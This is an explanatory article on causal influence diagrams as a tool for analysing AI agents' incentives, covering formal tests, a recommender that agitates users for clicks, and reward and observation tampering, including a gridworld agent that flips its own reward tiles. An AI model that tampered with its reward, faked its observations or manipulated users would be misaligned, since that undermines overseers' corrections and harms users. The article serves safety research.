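# Causal Influence Diagrams and Whether Tampering and Shutdown Incentives Depend on an Agent's Architecture

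## What is a causal influence diagram, and why might it apply to any kind of agent?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent the agent's choices, the quantities it tries to maximise, and other relevant variables in its environment. Its arrows show which variables causally influence which others, and what the agent can observe before it acts. Researchers in AI safety use CIDs to work out when an artificial agent would gain by tampering with its reward, manipulating its observations or resisting shutdown. They often do this from the graph's structure alone, without numerical values or knowledge of how the agent makes decisions.

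*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, starts with an example that has four variables. An agent sees the state of its environment, $S_1$, and takes an action, $A_1$. The environment moves to a new state, $S_2$, and the agent collects a reward, $R_2$. In the diagram, the action is a decision node, drawn as a square, the reward is a utility node, drawn as a diamond, and the two states are chance nodes, drawn with rounded edges.

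Three of the arrows in this graph, $S_1 \to S_2$, $A_1 \to S_2$ and $S_2 \to R_2$, represent causal effects in the world. For example, $S_2 \to R_2$ means that changing $S_2$ could change the reward. The remaining arrow, $S_1 \to A_1$, is an information link because it runs into a decision. It means that the agent may let its action depend on $S_1$, but does not specify whether or how it does. No arrow runs directly from $A_1$ to $R_2$, so the action can affect the reward only through the next state.

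*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a fitness example to illustrate a missing information link. A machine-learning system recommends a calorie intake (the decision) to improve a user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the system observes only the step count from a tracker and has to use it as a proxy. In the diagram, physical activity has arrows to both step count and fitness. The decision has an information link from step count but not from physical activity.

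### From the graph to a model

Formally, a CID is a directed acyclic graph $\mathcal{G}$, which means its edges are arrows that never form a loop. Its nodes fall into three sets: structure nodes $\mathbf{X}$ (also called chance nodes), decision nodes $\mathbf{D}$ and utility nodes $\mathbf{U}$. The parents of a node $V$, written $\mathbf{Pa}^V$, are the nodes with arrows into it. The parents of a decision are exactly what the agent observes when it decides.

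A graph of this kind has no numbers in it. To supply them, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced the structural causal influence model (SCIM), and Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it as a tuple $\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{F}, P \rangle$:

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram.
- $\mathcal{E}$ contains one background variable for each node. All the randomness in the model sits here.
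- $\mathbf{F}$ contains one function for each node that is not a decision. The function $f^V$ takes the values of $V$'s parents and of its background variable, and returns the value of $V$.
- $P$ is a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

The decision node has no function, so the agent must choose one. This function is called a policy, $\pi : \mathrm{dom}(\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{\mathcal{E}^D\}) \to \mathrm{dom}(D)$, where "dom" means the set of values a variable can take. It maps each possible observation to a decision, and the background variable $\mathcal{E}^D$ lets the agent randomise. With a policy in place, every node has a function, and the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, $\mathcal{M}_\pi$, which fixes the probability of every outcome. An optimal policy maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, the expected sum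 of the utility nodes.

Suppose that in the four-variable example, $S_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent chooses 0 or 1. $S_2$ equals 1 with probability 0.9 when the action matches $S_1$ and with probability 0.1 when it does not, and the reward equals $S_2$. The optimal policy copies $S_1$ and gets an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a policy that ignores $S_1$.

An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that $X = x$. Suppose the agent follows the optimal policy and an onlooker sees it choose 1. The onlooker can infer that $S_1$ was 1 and expect a reward of 0.9. If an intervention forces the action to 1 instead, $S_1$ is still a coin flip, so the action matches it half the time and the expected reward is 0.5. The value that a variable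 $W$ takes under $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$ is written $W_x$. A soft intervention replaces the function for $X$ with a different function of the same parents instead of a constant.

The theory of incentives requires nested subscripts. Carey and colleagues illustrate them with a lecturer who may put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and through attendance. $L$ is whether the lecture is online, $A$ is attendance and $T$ is test performance. Then $T_{A_l}$ is how students would do if attendance changed to whatever it would be with the lecture online, while the lecture stayed offline. The nested term isolates the part of an effect that passes through one variable, which is necessary for asking whether an agent gains by controlling that variable.

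### Many steps, and a policy as one decision

Most of reinforcement learning takes place over many steps, and its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $\mathcal{P}_S(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of each next state, a reward function $\mathcal{R}$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The objective is a policy that maximises the expected return

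$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\right].$$

A diagram of an MDP repeats the four-variable pattern at each time step. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows three steps, but the pattern extends to any number. Each state $S_i$ has an arrow to its reward $R_i$ and an information link to the action $A_i$, and $S_i$ and $A_i$ both have arrows to $S_{i+1}$. If the agent already knows the transition and reward functions, a single information link from the current state to each action is enough, because the current state in an MDP contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future.

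A learning agent does not know the transition and reward functions at the start, so its diagram includes hidden nodes, $\Theta^T$ and $\Theta^R$, for the unknown parts of those functions. It also adds links to the agent's actions from its past actions and rewards, which now provide useful evidence. If the agent cannot see the state directly, the diagram adds observation nodes and omits the links from states to actions. A formalism with fixed probabilities can therefore include agents that are unsure about their environment, because the model contains a prior over the hidden nodes and an optimal policy updates on the evidence as it comes in. But this represents learning as ideal inference inside the policy and does not model how a training algorithm changes a neural network from one update to the next.

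With many action nodes, the agent has to select a policy for each, as *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) explains. Langlois and Everitt simplify this by making the whole policy, $\Pi$, the only decision node, with an arrow to every action. The actions become chance nodes whose values depend on the policy and the current state. In an environment with three states and two actions, there are $2^3 = 8$ deterministic policies that assign one action to each state, and the agent picks one of these (or a randomised policy) at the outset. Having only one decision node matters because *Agent Incentives* proves its theorems only for diagrams with one decision. According to Everitt and colleagues, one decision is enough for supervised learning (in which a system learns from examples with correct answers), bandit problems (in which each choice brings a reward and has no later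 consequences) and choosing a policy in an MDP.

### Where the diagrams come from

Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams in decision analysis to help people and firms make better choices. Those diagrams had decision and utility nodes, but their arrows did not have to be causal. The causal part comes from Judea Pearl, whose structural models give interventions and counterfactuals a precise meaning. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with first combining Pearl's approach with game theory, in diagrams with several agents. Philip Dawid had proposed a close precursor of the SCIM in 2002.

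From 2019 on, Tom Everitt and his co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, used the diagrams to predict what a decision-maker will do rather than to advise it. In *Agent Incentives*, they write that they "invert the perspective". Researchers still use the diagrams, including for problems well outside those the group first studied. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for instance, uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

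### Four kinds of system

Such predictions would be most useful if they worked for any system a laboratory might build, and laboratories build several kinds. A reinforcement learner adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect more reward. A planner simulates the outcomes of possible actions in a model, scores them, and chooses an action based on the scores. A predictor outputs answers or forecasts, and is trained for accuracy rather than for any effect on the world. A hybrid combines several of these. The usual example is a language model that was trained to predict text, then trained with reinforcement learning, and now uses tools such as a browser or a code interpreter.

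All four already have diagrams of some sort. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* contains separate diagrams for reinforcement learning, agents that plan with a model, supervised question-answering, and collections of AI services that feed their outputs to one another. For language-model agents, *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has the agent construct a diagram of its own task, with external factors as chance nodes, available actions as decision nodes and objectives as utility nodes. The agent then acts on the diagram and revises it. This method prompts a model to reason about consequences, but it is not evidence that the diagram describes how the model actually chooses, because a diagram that is easy to draw for a system can still be wrong about it.

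### Two claims about architecture

The definition of an optimal policy does not depend on how the policy was found. Gradient descent, exhaustive search and a lucky guess all qualify, provided they end at a policy that maximises expected utility. This is why causal influence diagrams seem to apply to any kind of agent. Carey and colleagues wrote in 2020 that incentive analysis can predict behaviour, imperfectly, if one assumes only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. In a 2021 progress post, Everitt and colleagues claimed that a bare diagram often suffices to infer important aspects of incentives "with minimal assumptions about implementation details". *Incentives from a Causal Perspective*, a later post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, likewise presents incentives as forces that one can study without fully understanding a system's internal workings.

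Yet a sentence in the abstract of the first paper, the one with the fitness tracker, seems to point the other way. It says that different algorithms and training paradigms can lead to different diagrams. The paper presents this as an advantage, because the method can then identify algorithms with problematic incentives. If the choice of algorithm can change the diagram, it can change the incentives, and the algorithm is surely an implementation detail.

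There is no contradiction, but there are two claims here and readers can easily run them together.

The claim about the theorems is that they hold for any agent the diagram describes, so it is conditional on the diagram being right. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) in effect describes the analysis as starting from "a given causal graph" and deriving incentives from it. If the graph is right and the policy is optimal, it doesn't matter how the agent came by that policy. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume perfect rationality throughout, which is "almost always unrealistic", and that they also assume the agent reasons causally about its actions. They defend the rationality assumption as a limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. Refuting the claim about the theorems would require finding a step in a proof that depends on how the policy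 came about.

A much stronger claim is that a single diagram of an environment describes every agent that one might place in it, whatever its architecture. The theorems don't support this claim, because they take the diagram as given, and there are reasons to doubt it. For a system that forecasts share prices, the diagram depends on where the training labels come from. It has an arrow from answer to label if the labels come from a market in which people have already traded on the system's answers, but not if they come from a source that the answers never reach. The network could be identical in both cases. Langlois and Everitt go further and use their diagrams to show the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which they warn may differ from the true structure of the process that generates its data. Used this way, two algorithms in the same environment may need different diagrams.

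The difference matters to an engineer who has a diagram of a reinforcement learner with a shutdown button and wants to replace the learner with a planner. If one diagram fits every architecture, the old analysis still applies. If only the theorems are general, the engineer has to redraw the diagram, which requires knowing something about how the new system works. *Agent Incentives* notes that the causal relationships often follow directly from the design choices for an agent and its objective. The paper offers this as reassurance that the diagram will not be hard to draw, but it also means that the diagram may reflect some of the implementation details that the theorems don't require.

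## How is an incentive read from a diagram, and what does the proof assume about the agent?

The theorems are supposed to hold for any agent that a diagram describes. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four concepts and give a test for each that needs only the graph. Value of information and value of control concern what an agent would gain by knowing or controlling more than it does. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives concern how its best policies use the information and influence it already has.

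### Value of information and value of control

A variable $X$ has value of information if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing it before making decision $D$. To check this, one compares the maximum expected utility with and without an information link $X \to D$. $X$ cannot be downstream of $D$, because the link would then create a cycle.

The comparison needs numbers, but the graph alone sometimes shows that the answer must be no. The tool for this is d-separation, a rule for working out which variables are independent once certain others are known. One traces every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks for a block:

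- In a chain $A \to W \to B$ or a fork $A \leftarrow W \to B$, knowing $W$ blocks the path.
- A collider $A \to W \leftarrow B$ blocks the path unless $W$ or one of its descendants is known.

An observation $X$ is nonrequisite, meaning that the agent can do without it, if every path from $X$ to the utility nodes downstream of the decision has a block once the decision and the other observations are known:

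$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits value of information for $X$ if and only if $X$ fails this condition in the graph with the link $X \to D$ added.

In the fitness example, the step count connects to fitness through a fork with physical activity in the middle. The system cannot observe activity, so the path is open and the step count is requisite. Activity has its own arrow to fitness, so the diagram also admits value of information for activity. If the designers let the system observe activity directly, the fork closes and the step count becomes nonrequisite, which means the system can ignore it without performing worse.

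The minimal reduction $\mathcal{G}^{\min}$ is the graph that remains after deleting the information link from every nonrequisite observation. The tests for value of control and for response incentives both use it.

A variable $X$ has value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by choosing how $X$ behaves. Let $u^*$ be the highest expected utility that any policy achieves in the model, and $u^*(g^X)$ the highest after a soft intervention $g^X$ on $X$. Then $X$ has value of control if $u^*(g^X) > u^*$ for some $g^X$. A diagram admits positive value of control for $X$ if and only if $\mathcal{G}^{\min}$ has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. The path may pass through the decision, because controlling $X$ can help either by raising utility directly or by giving the agent better information.

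Value of control includes things that the agent has no way to affect. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even when no move could make that happen. Value of information likewise includes things that the agent has no way to observe. A pilot would gain from knowing the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. Carey and colleagues introduced narrower concepts to exclude such cases.

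### Response incentives

A policy responds to $X$ if some intervention on $X$ would change the decision, that is, if $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ for some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the background variables. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$. The agent need not observe $X$ itself, because a change in $X$ can affect the decision through something the agent does observe.

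A diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if $\mathcal{G}^{\min}$ has a directed path from $X$ to $D$. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school, with accuracy as the utility. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attended, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects the grade, but gender affects none of these.

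Gender is nonrequisite here, so the minimal reduction drops its link to the prediction but keeps the path from race through high school to the prediction. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though gender is an input to the predictor and race is not. When such an incentive is present, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing an applicant's race would change the prediction.

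If the university stops using high school as an input, the response incentive on race disappears, but race gains value of information. It had none before because race added nothing to predicting the grade once the school was known. If a designer later added race as an input, the predictions would depend on it.

A response incentive does not specify how the agent responds. A system that obeys a stop button and one that tries to disable it both respond to the button.

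### Instrumental control incentives

There is an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on $X$ if the agent's decision affects its utility by way of $X$. The nested counterfactual isolates that route. Suppose the agent decides as usual, but $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. The agent's utility is then $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. Given observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$, there is an ICI on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

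$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq 0$$

for some alternative decision $d$. A diagram admits an ICI on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision, through $X$, to a utility node: $D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$. The chess opponent's resignation drops out if no move can cause it, because no path then leads from the decision to it.

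### A recommender with numbers

Everitt and colleagues illustrate ICIs with a recommender system that chooses a post to show and earns utility when the user clicks. In the diagram, arrows run from the post to the user's opinion, and from both the post and the opinion to the click. Suppose the click probability is 0.4, plus 0.2 if the post is political, plus 0.3 if the user is agitated.

| Post | User | Click probability |
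|---|---|---|
| Political | Agitated | 0.9 |
| Political | Calm | 0.6 |
| Apolitical | Agitated | 0.7 |
| Apolitical | Calm | 0.4 |

The user starts calm. A political post always agitates the user and an apolitical post never does, so the only click probabilities that arise are 0.9 and 0.4. The optimal policy shows the political post and gets a click with probability 0.9.

We can check for an ICI on opinion by keeping the political post and setting the user's opinion to calm, as it would have been after an apolitical post. This changes expected utility from 0.9 to 0.6, so there is an ICI on opinion.

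By contrast, the user's opinion has no value of control in this model. If the agent could set the opinion at will, it would choose agitation, which the political post already produces, so the maximum would stay at 0.9.

The definition uses $\neq$ rather than $>$, so it also covers influence that lowers the agent's utility. Suppose instead that political posts add 0.3 to the click probability and agitation subtracts 0.1. The agent still shows the political post, because the click probability is then 0.6 rather than 0.4. The agent has an ICI on opinion even though the probability would be 0.7 if the user stayed calm.

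Everitt and colleagues propose removing the incentive by scoring the system on the clicks that a separately trained model predicts for the user's original opinions. The influenced opinion then has no path to the utility node, so there is no ICI on it. With the numbers in the table, the political post now scores 0.6 and the apolitical post 0.4, so the system still chooses the political post and the user still ends up agitated.

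### What the proofs use

A graphical test is sound if it never clears a variable that has the incentive in some model with that graph. The soundness proof for ICIs is short. Take any model compatible with the graph and any policy $\pi$, and suppose there is no path $D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$. Then one of two things must be true:

- There is no path from $D$ to $X$. Changing the decision leaves $X$ as it was, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for every setting of the background variables.
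- There is no path from $X$ to any utility node. Changing $X$ leaves utility as it was, so $\mathcal{U}_x(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every value $x$.

Either way $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$, so the expected difference is zero and there is no ICI.

The definition mentions optimal policies, but the proof that an incentive is absent doesn't require $\pi$ to be optimal. It holds for a random policy, a half-trained network or a perfect planner, provided that the decision depends only on the observations in the diagram and the agent's own randomness. This strongly supports the claim that the theorems don't depend on architecture. However, the proof excludes only an effect on the utility node through $X$, so a system that in fact pursues something other than that utility could still gain by influencing $X$.

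The proof for response incentives starts from an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and divides the agent's observations into requisite and nonrequisite ones. It then picks one possible set of values for the nonrequisite observations and builds a new policy, $\tilde{\pi}$, that always acts as $\pi^*$ would if the nonrequisite observations had those values. Given the decision and the requisite observations, the nonrequisite ones carry no further information about utility, so $\tilde{\pi}$ achieves the same expected utility as $\pi^*$. If $\mathcal{G}^{\min}$ has no path from $X$ to $D$, then $\tilde{\pi}$ is an optimal policy that does not respond to $X$, so there is no response incentive on $X$.

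Even when a diagram admits no response incentive on a variable, some optimal policies may still respond to it. Suppose half the students from a certain high school get a B and half get a C, whatever their gender, and the predictor scores 1 for a correct grade and 0 for a wrong one. Predicting a B for everyone is right half the time, and so is predicting a B for men and a C for women. Both policies are optimal, but the second treats men and women differently although the diagram admits no response incentive on gender. Which policy a trained network learns can depend on its starting weights and training algorithm, which the diagram doesn't include.

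A university needs a stronger condition to guarantee that no policy can respond to gender, however the system arrived at that policy. The full graph, not only its minimal reduction, must have no directed path from gender to the prediction. In practice, this means withholding gender and anything it affects from the system.

The proofs for value of information and value of control compare the highest utility attainable in two versions of a model. They describe what an ideal agent could gain, which may differ from what a particular learner gains. A learner might gain nothing from a useful input because it never learns to use it, or might do better with a nonrequisite input because its policy was already poor.

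All the tests except the one for value of information also require the arrows to be causal, and data on the agent's own behaviour cannot always confirm that they are. Everitt and colleagues show this with two diagrams that give identical probabilities under every policy, although only one has an arrow from $X$ to the utility. The same problem can arise with the recommender. Political posts always agitate the user, so a diagram with no arrow from opinion to click, in which the post alone raises the click probability by 0.5, fits anything an observer could record. That diagram has no ICI on opinion. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to change the user's opinion without changing the post.

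### Why a path does not prove an incentive

The tests are also complete, meaning they rule out an incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so. Carey (2024) proves this for ICIs in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* by building a model for any graph with a path $D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$. The decision is 0 or 1, each node on the path copies the node before it, and every other variable is fixed at 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the later nodes would copy that 0 and utility would drop to 0, so the model has an ICI on $X$.

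A single model with the incentive is enough to show that the diagram admits it, but the model an engineer cares about may not have it, because an arrow permits a dependence without requiring one. If agitation added nothing to the click probability, the recommender could have the same graph, including the path through opinion, and no ICI on opinion. The same would be true if two effects of opinion cancelled each other out.

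An observation can help predict an agent's utility without helping the agent choose. Suppose users click more on rainy days, by the same amount whichever post they see. If the recommender can observe the weather, the weather is d-connected to clicks and therefore requisite, but knowing it would not change the best post. So the completeness proof for value of information could not simply reuse the known result that d-connected variables are dependent in some model. Everitt and colleagues had to construct a model in which the observation changes what the agent should do.

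A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive involving a variable but cannot prove that one exists. Carey says nobody has established how often an incentive exists when the diagram admits one. He suggests that an argument might work similar to the one for d-connected variables, which are dependent in almost all models with a given graph. If it did, a path in the diagram would be good evidence of an incentive, though possibly a very small one.

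The graph does not show how strong an incentive is. The ICI in the recommender is worth 0.3, the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, but the graph would be identical if it were worth 0.001. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives. Someone who knows the functions can calculate the strength directly, but Carey points out that a person with enough experimental data might calculate the safety property itself and not need the graph. The criteria are most useful when designers know what affects what but not by how much.

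### Influence as a side effect

In the redesigned recommender, the political post agitates the user even though the agent gains nothing from the agitation. The absence of an ICI may be worth little if the user ends up in the same state. Everitt and colleagues state that ICIs leave out side effects. All optimal policies may affect $X$ in the same way even if there is no ICI on $X$.

Carey's comparison of ICIs with intent, which draws on a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, helps explain why the redesign failed to change the choice. In one version of intent, an agent that chooses policy $\pi^*$ over a worse policy $\pi'$ intends to influence $X$ if fixing $X$ at the value it would have under $\pi'$ makes $\pi^*$ no better than $\pi'$. An ICI requires only that utility changes. In the recommender, holding opinion calm reduces the political post's utility from 0.9 to 0.6, which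 is still above the alternative's 0.4. There is an ICI on opinion but no intent to influence it, because the agent would choose the political post anyway.

Now suppose that political posts subtract 0.1 from the click probability and agitation still adds 0.3. A system scored by real clicks chooses the political post, which has a click probability of 0.6, over the apolitical post, which has 0.4. It makes this choice because the political post influences opinion. Scoring by original opinions holds opinion calm, which lowers the political post's probability to 0.3 and makes the system switch to the apolitical post.

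Carey defines an impact incentive to cover side effects as well. An agent has an impact incentive on $X$, relative to a baseline policy, if every optimal policy moves $X$ away from its baseline value by more than a set threshold. A diagram admits an impact incentive on $X$ if and only if $X$ and some utility node are both descendants of the decision. Neither has to be a descendant of the other. The redesigned recommender meets this condition, and with the numbers in the table it has an impact incentive on opinion relative to a policy of showing apolitical posts.

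A designer could respond with an impact measure, a penalty $\lambda$ for moving the user's opinion from its baseline. The political post then scores $0.6 - \lambda$ against 0.4, so any penalty above 0.2 makes the system choose the apolitical post. The penalty also creates an arrow from opinion to utility, so the ICI on opinion returns, but now the agent gains by keeping the opinion at its baseline. An ICI shows that the agent's utility depends on how it influences the variable. The designer still has to work out which influence increases utility, so an ICI alone is not a sign of danger.

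### When a proxy restores the manipulation

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raise a more serious objection to scoring by original opinions. The agent has to estimate what the user would have done if their opinion had stayed the same while everything else changed. That situation may never occur, so the agent's data may not show what would happen in it.

Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent to sell an expensive weapon. The player at first correctly believes that a longsword and a flashy, overpriced mace are equally good. Losing to an opponent who has the mace changes how the player ranks the weapons, but it also teaches them how to use a mace. The designers want a score based on what the player would buy with the original ranking and the new knowledge. No real player is in that state, because the ranking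 and the knowledge change together.

Two explanations fit every sale the agent has seen. If the agent attributes purchases to the player's ranking, the redesign works and the agent predicts a sale of the cheaper longsword. If it attributes them to the player's knowledge, restoring the original ranking does not change its prediction, and it still pushes the mace. The problem does not arise when the expensive weapon is another sword, because either match teaches the player the same skills.

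The same thing can happen in the recommender. In the version where political posts make users less likely to click and agitation makes them more likely to, the logs contain only political posts with a click rate of 0.6 and apolitical posts with a click rate of 0.4. A click model that attributes the whole difference to the type of post fits these logs perfectly. When the input specifies a calm user, the model still predicts a click rate of 0.6 for the political post, although the true rate is 0.3, so the system keeps agitating users.

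Armstrong and Gorman add that richer data may not solve this. If a few players end up in the missing state, they are likely to be unusual. An artist, for instance, might ignore how the weapons perform and buy the mace for its looks. The agent would then base its treatment of every player on that artist.

One of the researchers behind the diagrams replied under the post and agreed that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced. The researcher said the group had renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to separate deliberate control from side effects. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than a side effect, because an agent could learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The researcher accepted that there might be subtleties there.

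Armstrong's answer seems right, but it doesn't refute the theorem. In the faulty click model, the influenced opinion still has no path to the utility node, so by definition there is no ICI. The agent can still score higher by agitating the user, because the direct arrow from post to score lets the post serve as a proxy for the opinion it produces. The diagram correctly shows which variables the score depends on, but it cannot show whether the function behind an arrow was learned correctly, and the safety of this design depends on that function.

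Carey describes a related measurement problem. The clicks a user would have made if their opinions had stayed the same are counterfactual, so no experiment can reveal them without further assumptions. He cites work in which Micah Carroll and colleagues infer such clicks from gradual shifts in users' behaviour, under one set of assumptions. The problem is easier to avoid for impact measures, because a designer can compare the distribution of opinions under two policies, which an experiment can measure.

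The redesign can still help. Koen Holtman, who has published similar agent designs, gave an example in a comment under Armstrong and Gorman's post. A system picks a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves as soon as they decline a link. They click a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. They click the first panda link with probability 0.4, but reading that post makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later panda link. The expected number of clicks is $5 \times 0.4 = 2$ for five panda posts and about 0.97 for five cat posts. If the system ignores the change in taste, it scores the panda sequence at only about 0.66 and shows cat posts. Holtman also warned that the redesign cannot help if every available post changes opinions, and that real recommenders pool data from many users, which makes original opinions harder to separate from influenced ones. Training on one post per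 user would keep them separate but discard most of the data.

### Changing structure and other agents

Everything so far assumes a single, fixed graph. Everitt and colleagues concede that causal diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. For example, a recommender might later gain the ability to send notifications, which would give it a new way to influence the user's opinions. A cautious analyst could draw every arrow that might become active. The soundness theorems would still apply, but with more arrows the analyst could rule out incentives for fewer variables.

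In some problems, which variables exist depends on what the agent does. Carey notes that game theorists handle such problems with trees, where a variable can exist on one branch but not another. If a variable is missing from some branches, an intervention's effect on it can be undefined. Carey leaves graphical tests for trees to future work.

A different problem arises when a rival can observe the agent's policy and adapt to it. The policy may then affect the world through the rival's reasoning, a route that the original graph does not show. Carey warns that incentives could then exist that the single-agent test had ruled out. The theorem would still hold, but the graph would be missing a causal connection, so an analyst would be wrong to take the absence of a path as proof of safety. Treating rivals as agents can also rule out some incentives that the single-agent test allows, because assuming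 that rivals act rationally leaves fewer possible models.

### Several decisions

How value of information extends to several decisions depends on what the agent remembers. An agent has perfect recall if, at each decision, it can use all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. Solubility is a weaker condition that lets the agent forget information it no longer needs. If a diagram is soluble, one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last decision. A diagram is not soluble if, for example, two decisions affect the same utility and neither can depend on the other.

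Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proposed a graphical test for diagrams with several decisions in 2000. Chris van Merwijk, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proved in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) that this test is complete for soluble diagrams, meaning that if it fails to rule out value of information for a variable, some model with that graph has it. Insoluble diagrams still lack a complete test. Carey shows in his thesis that for many of them, observations that the best existing test cannot rule out matter in some model, which brings a complete test closer.

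A response or control incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at another. In Carey's example, a combination lock has two dials and opens only when both are at 9. The agent sets one dial and then the other, and gets a utility of 1 if the lock opens. If the first dial is at 9, there is an ICI on the second, since its position determines whether the lock opens. There is no ICI on the second dial if the first is at 8, because the lock can't open.

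He therefore distinguishes incentives by the policies the agent might follow at its other decisions. An incentive may exist under all policies, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy of any kind. The ICI on the second dial exists under all optimal policies but not under all policies.

An analyst can rule out all four versions of an incentive with the single-decision test, by picking one decision and treating the others as ordinary chance nodes. Carey proves that if the graph then has no suitable path, none of them exists. This holds because a chance node can represent any policy the agent might follow at the decision it replaces.

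Until a system's policy is optimal, its incentives at one step can depend on how far training has progressed on the other steps. For example, a half-trained system that always turns the first dial to 8 has no ICI on the second, and it acquires one only when training corrects the first choice.

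## How do reward tampering and observation tampering show up in the diagrams?

When an agent's utility is a reward computed by a machine, the machine can lie on a path from the agent's decision to its utility, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to everything that turns the state of the world into the agent's reward. That usually includes a reward function (typically a computer program), sensors that supply its input, and some way for a user to correct the reward function.

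Reward function tampering is improper influence on the reward function's program or on the feedback that trains it. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Observation tampering is improper influence on the information that reaches the reward function. For example, a self-driving car might discover a GPS bug that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

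### The path through the reward function

In an ordinary MDP, the reward function never changes, so the agent has no way to influence it. Everitt and colleagues add a node $\Theta^R_t$ for the implemented reward function, the one in force at time $t$, and a node $\Theta^R_*$ for the one the user intends. The agent receives $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$, but the user wants it to maximise $R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$. Between time steps the implemented function changes with probability

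$$P(\Theta^R_{t+1} \mid \Theta^R_t, \Theta^R_*, S_t, A_t),$$

which covers both corrections by the user and interference by the agent.

The agent can now increase its reward in two ways. It can change the world, as the user wants, through the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, or it can change how the world is scored, through $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$. Because of the second path, the diagram admits an ICI on the reward function, although an agent whose reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state would gain nothing by changing it.

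Tampering and legitimate correction look the same in the graph, because both pass through $\Theta^R_2$. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as influence that breaks the conditions under which the user expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one. A designer has to state those conditions separately from the graph and decide which part of the environment counts as the reward function.

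Their main example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each time step is

$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The user wants diamonds, so the intended values are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with a reward function that rewards rocks instead. Two tiles control these values, and when the agent stands on one of them, the value switches between −1 and 1. The user occupies another tile and sets both values correctly when the agent walks over it. The agent should not walk around the user or step on the tiles that control the reward.

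A standard agent, which maximises the reward it receives, sets both values to 1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it gets a reward of 2 at every step, while the intended reward function would give 0.

### Scoring the future with the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem when designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. He proposed that an agent should simulate the future and score it with the reward function it has now. This is current-reward-function optimisation. At time $k$, the agent maximises

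$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_t),$$

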